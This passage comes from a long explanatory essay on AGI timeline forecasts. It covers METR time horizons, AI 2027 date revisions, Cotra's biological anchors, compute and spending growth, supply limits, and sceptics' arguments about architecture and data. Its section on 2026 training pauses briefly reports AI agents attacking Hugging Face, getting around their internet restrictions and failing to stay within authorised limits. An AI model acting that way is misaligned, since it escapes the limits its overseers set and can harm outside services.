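so the horizon becomes infinite within three and a half years. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, seven of them take 24 months, but the infinite horizon is 80 months away. (Both percentages are illustrations, not the project's own estimates.) The exact rate hardly matters for year-long tasks, but it matters enormously for anyone who thinks that no finite horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers.

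An AI's horizon could conceivably be infinite, since somebody who can manage a five-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a ten-year one. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI could technically have no limit. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point before such a system existed. AI's help with AI research could also shorten the doubling time.

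The data do not show whether the bend has begun. METR compared curves for AI models up to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than one that shoots up to infinity. Doublings have come faster since then, as the model would predict. But the data so far would look much the same if growth had sped up only once, in 2024, when developers began to expand reinforcement learning.

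### How its authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander said much the same at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, answering "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast.

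At the turn of 2026 the group published its new model, with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Press reports gave typical values from the model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) lists them as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay largely to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the earlier model had left out. These dates were soon revised.

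By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to mid-2028 and Lifland had moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Part of the change came from switching to METR's larger set of tasks, which gave shorter doubling times. But they also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August Lifland and colleagues brought the dates forward slightly again, and said their evidence had improved more than their dates had changed.

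The biggest revision came in November, when Kokotajlo wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had earlier given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred.

The group based this last change mostly on METR's report about Anthropic, rather than on the time horizon. It calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Zvi thinks much of this could have been known earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, but he also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

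Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which counters the common accusation that they simply push such dates back as each deadline approaches. New evidence can change the forecasts a lot. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved about three years earlier, mostly because of a single estimate with a wide margin of error. A more precise measurement, or one from another company, could move it by years again.

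## Models that turn computing power and spending into a date

Forecasters can also work from the inputs to AI instead of its abilities. They estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then project the year when companies will be able to afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind, made in 2020, had a median of about 2050. A similar calculation using growth rates measured since then gives about 2030.

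### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing the brain.

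That question has several defensible answers, which she called biological anchors. The lowest is the amount of computation one brain does between birth and age 32. The highest is the amount all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, assuming the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm.

She gave most weight to anchors in between. These assume a network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, but that developers train in the way they train neural networks now. Training then takes

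C = F × H × N

operations. F is the number of operations the network performs while it handles as much data as a person does in one second. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. N is the number of such stretches of experience needed for training. H might be a second for finishing a sentence and years for running a research programme. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity, since it measures what a finished model can do.)

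Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ and the number of adjustable parameters at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. N grows with the number of parameters. If we simplify by treating the two as equal, C is 3 × 10³⁰ operations when H is one second and 10³⁸ when H is a year. Cotra's central estimates cover nearly the same range, from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, and she named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty.

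Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* summarises how she projected what developers could afford. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combined with the anchors, these projections gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

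### The error in the growth rate

Few forecasters who expect current methods to lead to AGI would still choose 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to trace most of the difference to the growth rate of effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

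Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, making algorithms 1.7 times as efficient each year. She lowered that figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a machine nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. She had said in the report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

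A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor from there, if it grew steadily:

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
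| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Her median was later than most of the dates in the fourth column because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

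Critics of the report mostly attacked its anchors, which do look arbitrary. But the long-horizon anchor, which requires 100,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon one, comes only five years later at the faster growth rate. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's result would barely change if the report kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

The corrected dates are still weaker evidence than they look. Crox could replace the growth rates with measurements, but nobody can measure how much computation AGI requires until somebody has built it. Developers have probably passed only the lowest anchor, and the world has not been transformed, which is evidence against that anchor but not much evidence about the others.

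### Feedback from AI and from the economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, written like Cotra's for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, models AI speeding up its own development. Cotra's spending and efficiency curves did not include this effect. In Davidson's model, effective compute is software quality multiplied by operations per dollar and by dollars spent on the largest training run. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the work of improving software and chips, and more of the wider economy that pays for them.

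Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, but thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. His estimate rose to 12 years when he modelled the bottlenecks in human research more fully, then fell to five when he added help from AI. When he varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median was about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 12.

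Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave for the same requirements. He allowed for help from AI and for higher spending on the largest training run. Crox reran the model with newer growth rates and got a date of 2030.

Companies will pay for more chips only if they expect a return, so *GATE* (2025), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, makes investment depend on the returns from AI. One part of the model converts investment into effective compute. Another converts that compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them. A third calculates economic output, some of which goes back into chips and research. GATE gives no single date for AGI because the result depends on the assumptions each user chooses.

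In GATE, building capacity quickly costs extra, and energy limits can hold back growth. But investment decisions are made by an imaginary planner who wants to maximise everyone's consumption over time and who, in the basic version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Real companies lack this foresight and can go bankrupt if revenue arrives two years late. Epoch AI offers an optional version with uncertainty, which it expects to produce more moderate investment. Like Davidson's model, GATE also leaves out the supply and quality of training data.

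The AI Futures Project's model is similar, but it relies on time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models as thoroughly as climate models are tested, because governments and investors increasingly rely on compute-based forecasts.

### Current growth rates

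80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives most of the current figures. The lower figure for training comes from Epoch AI data reported by Astral Codex Ten.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train the largest models | 3.6 to just over 4 times |
| All computation available for training and running AI | 3 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times |
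| Effective compute for training | 11 to 12 times |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | 3 times in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, 5.5 so far in 2026 |

Computing power used for training has grown faster than total computing power because companies have given training a larger share of their chips. That share cannot grow forever, so growth in training computation must eventually slow to the growth rate of the total.

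Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain entry. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much computation different models need to reach the same performance, and their estimates can differ tenfold between tasks. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the date for the medium-horizon anchor in the earlier table would move from 2031 to 2033.

### Seven trillion dollars

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but data centres account for most of the increase. If it kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach

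$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion in 2030.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so four companies would be investing about 7% of it. At the same growth rate, their spending would exceed today's entire world output by 2035. The growth therefore has to slow within about a decade, whatever happens in AI.

Spending growth could slow much sooner, since the 77% rate comes from a single year. At 40% a year, spending in 2030 would be $2.8 trillion.

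The companies also need to earn the money back. On the 77% path they would spend about $15 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Writing the equipment off over five years would cost them roughly $3 trillion a year, before power and staff. 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion, so it would have to grow thirtyfold to cover that. If revenue keeps tripling every year, this would take just over three years, and at the pace of 2026 it would take two.

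For the spending trend to continue to 2030, customers would have to buy $3 trillion worth of AI a year. White-collar workers earn about a quarter of world output, or some $25 trillion, so AI would have to do work worth a noticeable fraction of their pay. 80,000 Hours guesses that systems bringing in $10 trillion a year in revenue would be close to AGI, in the sense of being able to do most remote work. Extending the trend to 2030 therefore assumes that AI will be able to do much more than it can now. The spending plans show that investors expect this, but they are not independent evidence that it will happen.

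### Chips, power and researchers

Even with unlimited money, companies could be limited by the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Production of AI chips could grow quickly while it took over capacity from mobile phone chips, but AI chips now use around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories.

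Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. According to 80,000 Hours, ASML might be able to support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, available computation would then grow by a little over 50% a year, instead of tripling. If spending on chips still rose by 77% a year, most of the extra money would go into higher prices. AI chips also need very fast memory, which few companies make in quantity, so a shortage could hold back production even if TSMC had spare capacity.

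Electricity is a looser limit. At current sales, AI chips will use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, though estimates run from 3.5% to more than 8%. Another tenfold increase would take 40% or more of US electricity, and permits and a lack of skilled workers could delay the power plants needed to supply it. But power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

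Improving algorithms takes researchers, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. No company can keep growing tenfold every four years for long. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the research by then.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise forecast that growth in computation would start slowing around 2029.

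### AGI by about 2030, or a longer wait

80,000 Hours concludes that AGI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fastest, and that if it has not arrived by roughly 2028 to 2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year drops.

Suppose AGI needs between one and a trillion times the effective compute of the models of late 2026, and each of the twelve tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. At one step a year, developers take four steps by the end of 2030, which gives AGI a 33% chance by then, or about 8% a year. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow by only 50% a year after that, a tenfold step takes 2.8 years and the yearly chance falls to about 3%. The median date for AGI is then 2036, rather than 2032 without the slowdown.

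The same slowdown affects a sceptic's forecast much more. Someone who is sure that AGI needs at least a billion times more effective compute would expect it no earlier than 2035 at today's growth rate, but no earlier than 2045 if growth slows after 2030. The argument therefore widens the disagreement between forecasters, since those who think AGI is close have a reason to expect it within a few years, while those who think it is far off have a reason to add a decade.

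80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that such AI will arrive later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of any other outcome. It says these estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The argument depends on more effective compute being the main thing needed to reach AGI. If AGI needs a different architecture, or data that nobody has collected, there is no particular reason to expect it during a period of rapid growth in computation. The argument also depends on when that growth slows, which some people expect to happen earlier and others later. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute.

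Reinforcement learning now uses most training computation, so the amount it uses can no longer grow much faster than the total. This is one reason to expect an early slowdown. If it slows progress in 2027, the period of rapid progress will be shorter than fast forecasters assume, and the first part of the calculation above should have fewer than four steps.

Those who expect the slowdown later, or not at all, reply that shortages become easier to fix when trillions of dollars depend on fixing them. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years and could invest far more. Researchers have also found a new way to improve AI every year or two, just as an older one was reaching its limits. Their most important argument is that AI may do enough of the research to make up for the shortage of people. That would help less with chips, because a new factory takes years to build however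 good its designers are.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies stopped some of their training for reasons unrelated to money or chips. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

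In September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their tool use. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

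A pause of a few weeks at one company delays AGI by a few weeks at most, and probably by less, because its competitors continue. Anthropic's pause did not prevent the speed-up that METR reported in November. A long pause across the whole industry would delay AGI much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, though he did not ask for a complete stop.

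Even an industry-wide pause in training might delay AGI by less than the length of the pause. If every company stopped training for two years but kept buying chips at the present rate, each would have about nine times as much computing power when it resumed. The lasting loss would be in progress on algorithms, and only if researchers also stopped running experiments. But companies that cannot release better models may not earn enough to keep buying chips, so a pause could slow the growth of computing power for years afterwards.

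Cotra did not model events of this kind and warned that her method therefore overstates the chance of an early date. 80,000 Hours assumes no major pause when it gives its odds. If there is a one-in-four chance of a pause long enough to rule out transformative AI in the next few years, the 40% estimate falls to 30%.

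## Whether architecture and data, rather than money, set the pace

Forecasts based on computing power assume that a model trained with enough of it will be AGI. But several prominent researchers argue that spending more on current designs will not produce AGI, because these designs lack some ability that people have or because developers will run short of suitable data.

Someone who believes that architecture and data, rather than money, set the pace can still expect language models to improve and to earn a great deal of money. The claim also implies no particular date, as the Cybernews poll showed. Its strong version is that no amount of spending would be enough, and its weaker version is that the amount needed is more than anyone could pay. Most of the evidence bears on the weaker version.

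### What present designs may lack

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, thinks the missing ability is a "world model". He means a system that predicts what the world will be like after an action (Brown University, 2026). A machine with such a model could predict the results of several actions and carry out the one that best meets its goal. In an interview covered by 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* (2026), LeCun says language models only pick the text that sounds most like a good plan, without simulating what the plan would do. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

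Predicting a video pixel by pixel is hopeless because most of the detail is unpredictable. Somebody who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but not in which direction. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable detail. 鉅亨網 cites LeWorldModel, a JEPA model from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters. It succeeded in 96% of attempts at a control task called Push-T and planned up to about 50 times faster than existing methods. Push-T is a simple task, so these results give little indication of whether the approach would work for a nurse's or an engineer's job.

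LeCun's position has not changed during 2026. In February, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that AI agents cannot exist without predicting the consequences of actions, and that language models cannot do this. That is hard to reconcile with the coding agents that thousands of programmers were already using. He concedes in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* that the models are getting very good at code. After a talk in Seoul in October, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his explanation in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which is that code and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world does not.

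The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail when a problem is unlike their training examples. In an October 2025 talk covered by R&D World (2026), he listed recent failures, such as models that cannot label the parts of an elephant. He would prefer hybrid systems with specialised parts, because he thinks the human mind works in several different ways. He also argues that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which can stop holding, and he took the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 as a sign that they had. His argument about scaling has held up poorly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, and progress since has been fast. In September 2026, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, Marcus took a position that is much easier to defend, disputing that OpenAI's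 new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2019 essay that general methods with more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. People often cite the essay in support of scaling up language models. Sutton now thinks these models are the wrong use of computation, because they imitate what people have written. He wants machines that learn as animals do, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. R&D World quotes his message saluting Marcus for making the case against language models early.

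François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that definition, a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can achieve it by training the system on enough similar tasks. A fair test has to use problems that neither the system nor its developer has prepared for.

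Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had found coding agents almost useless on a program he was writing because, he explained, they kept misreading the code as if it followed conventions common on the internet (Willison, 2025). Two months later, after trying newer agents, he said that some "powerful alien tool" was transforming his profession, as Wiblin recounts. He was talking about programming, so he may not have changed his forecast for AGI. But the defects he had taken as a sign of slow progress became much less troublesome within weeks.

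### Learning on the job

Another candidate for the missing ability is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has done the most to popularise this idea. In June 2025, he argued that companies found it hard to get ordinary work out of language models because the models lacked this ability (Patel, 2025).

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why it is hard for a model to keep learning. A model stores its knowledge in adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight helps store many different things, so training the model on something new can erase what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers do nearly all of a language model's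 training before release, and a user's corrections don't change its weights.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, illustrates why this matters with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that an employer does not want to build a training programme for every such task, and then another when the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, whereas a new colleague would learn from a few corrections.

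At that time Patel thought human-level continual learning was 5 to 10 years away and AGI perhaps one or two decades. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, agreed with him that continual learning was a serious bottleneck, but people at Anthropic did not. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That prediction looks likely to fail. In July 2026 Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning, and in late November Patel still said that models lack basic learning abilities. By then, though, Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, mainly because of how researchers might find the missing ability.

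### A law of diminishing returns

The argument about data rests partly on scaling laws. The standard form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

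| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 200 million | 0 | 1.95 | 3.64 |

The first row describes the Chinchilla model. Making it ten times larger more than halves the parameter term but leaves the data term unchanged. Even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.85 with the same data.

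Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses this to answer a common hope, that larger models will need as little data as people do. For a given training budget, the lowest error comes when a times the parameter term equals b times the data term. The parameter term is then 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. If unlimited parameters removed it completely, the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the total error, and the developer could manage with

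1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Setting both exponents to 0.35 gives about seven, so the conclusion hardly depends on the exact constants. If people need a hundred thousand times less data than models do, larger models of the same kind won't close the gap.

Nobody knows what value of L, if any, corresponds to AGI, so the formula does not show that AGI is out of reach. Its constants describe one architecture trained on one kind of text, and a better architecture or better data would change them. The formula also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent improvement has come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

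### How much text is left

LeCun says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text to be about ten times larger, at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate allows for quality and for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI expected developers to use it all at some point between 2026 and 2032.

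Patel estimates that the most advanced models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so some may already be near the limit. But by the Chinchilla formula, going from 30 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the error by only about 0.03, so developers would lose few easy gains if they ran out of new text. Sceptics worry more about a shortage of examples of skilled work, which people rarely write down in full.

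### What a child learns from

Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 100,000 times as much. According to the Chinchilla formula, a model of the present kind with only a child's 200 million tokens would have an error of at least 3.64, whatever its size. An error of 3.64 is equivalent to choosing blindly among 38 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. (This extends the formula to less data than its authors tested.)

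The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because part of the extra data gives them breadth. No adult matches a language model's combined knowledge of law, chemistry and Portuguese, and a person might also do badly at predicting the next word of an arbitrary web page. But AI systems also seem to need more data to learn a single skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel says that even if one counts the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving around, self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

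Evolution is the usual explanation for children's head start. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the most advanced models take up terabytes. The genome is too small to store a trained network, though it could specify a very good way of learning.

LeCun's explanation of the gap partly conflicts with Patel's. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out his arithmetic. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has had about 90 terabytes of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 megabytes a second passing through the optic nerves, which makes 115 terabytes. By LeCun's count, then, the child has had about as much data as the model, but the child's data show how objects move and what causes what.

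If LeCun is right, children are not especially efficient learners, and the remedy is to train on video. Patel objects that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as anyone else, so vision can't explain the difference. LeCun could answer that a blind child learns physics by touch and movement. But counting raw bytes still overstates what a child learns from seeing, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before.

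Video is plentiful. LeCun says people upload 100 terabytes of it to YouTube about every 30 minutes, or roughly 1.75 million terabytes a year. He thinks the obstacle is architecture, because generative models, which predict the data itself, work for text but fail on noisy, continuous data like video.

### Progress without the missing parts

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from late 2025. In October most programmers thought agents too unreliable to use, but by late December tens of thousands were delegating whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning or world models in those months, and sees no better explanation for the change than more data, compute and reinforcement learning.

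A steady improvement can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it does so in 90%. Someone watching the first agent might conclude that it cannot plan, when it only needs to make fewer mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also gives developers a way around the shortage of text, because they can use computing power to generate attempts at a problem and train the model on the successful ones. But the model must already have some chance of success. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will produce about 20 good examples in 1,000 attempts, while one that succeeds once in a million will probably produce none. Developers therefore pay experts to write out examples first, and Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

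AI has improved very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check. In mathematics, it went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

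Longer reasoning has helped too. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It is hard to judge how long this can continue, because nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Patel cites Toby Ord's estimate that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

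Anthropic is betting that models can do without continual learning. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, summarises Amodei's view that learning within a session falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. A model that can keep six months of work in its context window doesn't need to change its weights. Six months of full-time work at 2,000 words an hour is about two million words, which is not an absurd amount of text to store, though pictures and video would add far more.

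Storing the text is easier than using it well. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the two men discuss whether continual learning is necessary at all, and Amodei says that a model may perform worse on long inputs if its developer trained it on short ones. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks do not automatically carry over to long ones. He adds that people compress their experience instead of keeping a complete record of it, and that the compression seems to help them apply it to new situations.

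### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's tests are meant to measure the efficiency of learning directly. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the goal and the rules by experimenting, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says humans can solve all of the games.

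| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | Best models | Under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

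Google announced the Gemini score. The ARC-AGI-3 results come from the foundation's reports, most recently *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores date from the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The other harness let the model use features OpenAI designed for managing what it keeps in view during a long session. The Next Web gave the sceptical reading in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

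The 37-point gap shows that the model alone still loses track of what it has learned during a game, much as Patel's argument would predict, and that ordinary software can make up for this, at least in short games. The missing ability would matter little if the same software features also helped an agent through a month of office work. The scores don't show whether they would, and if the features only suit games of this kind, the 99.9% score is almost no evidence about jobs.

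The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months does not depend on the special harness, and it counts against the view that present designs cannot handle new problems at all. The table still offers some support for Chollet's idea. When the foundation changed the format from grids to games, the best AI score fell from most of the puzzles solved to almost none, while people managed both formats without special preparation. A system that learned as efficiently as people should not start from near zero each time. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

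### Work that nobody can replay

In all these successes, a program can check the result. Patel thinks a task must be checkable in this way and also "grindable", meaning that developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point.

His evidence is the slow progress of agents that operate ordinary websites and applications. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, so reinforcement learning should work well. But a thousand agents can't practise on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build copies of each website, and until recently that took a lot of human labour. He admits that other causes contribute, such as a shortage of good visual training data. He also expects the problem to shrink once AI can build the copies itself.

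Other skills have to be practised in settings that cannot be copied. Suppose an agent is learning to run a business, each attempt takes six months to show a result, and the agent needs 1,000 attempts. It would take 500 years to make them one after another. Making them in parallel would require 1,000 real businesses in different towns with different customers, so it would be hard to tell which decisions had affected the results. Court cases and election campaigns have the same problem. People who become good at such work need only a few dozen experiences, which is why Patel thinks learning from little data is essential for AGI and not merely a way to save money.

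According to Zvi, Amodei replies that more work can be checked than people think, because a large task breaks down into parts that can be checked separately. He also argues that training on checkable tasks improves performance on others, though less strongly. He puts the odds of what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years at 90%, and names tasks that cannot be checked as one of the main remaining doubts. Even if that doubt proved justified, he says, AI could still do everything that can be checked. Zvi largely agrees with him.

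Neither side has decisive evidence. Wiblin reports that METR and others find the amount of feedback available in a field to be the best single predictor of how fast AI improves there. That supports Patel's account of where progress comes from. But it shows only that progress will be slower in fields with less feedback, not that it will stop, and forecasters can differ widely on how much slower.

### What money can buy

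The choice between money and architecture is partly a false one, because money pays for the search for architectures. LeCun has raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, about a seven-hundredth of what four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A sceptic can fairly say that the money is going to the wrong place, but companies could redirect it, because the chips in a data centre can train a JEPA model as well as a language model. If LeCun's approach started to win, companies could move a large part of their computing power to it much faster than they could build new data centres.

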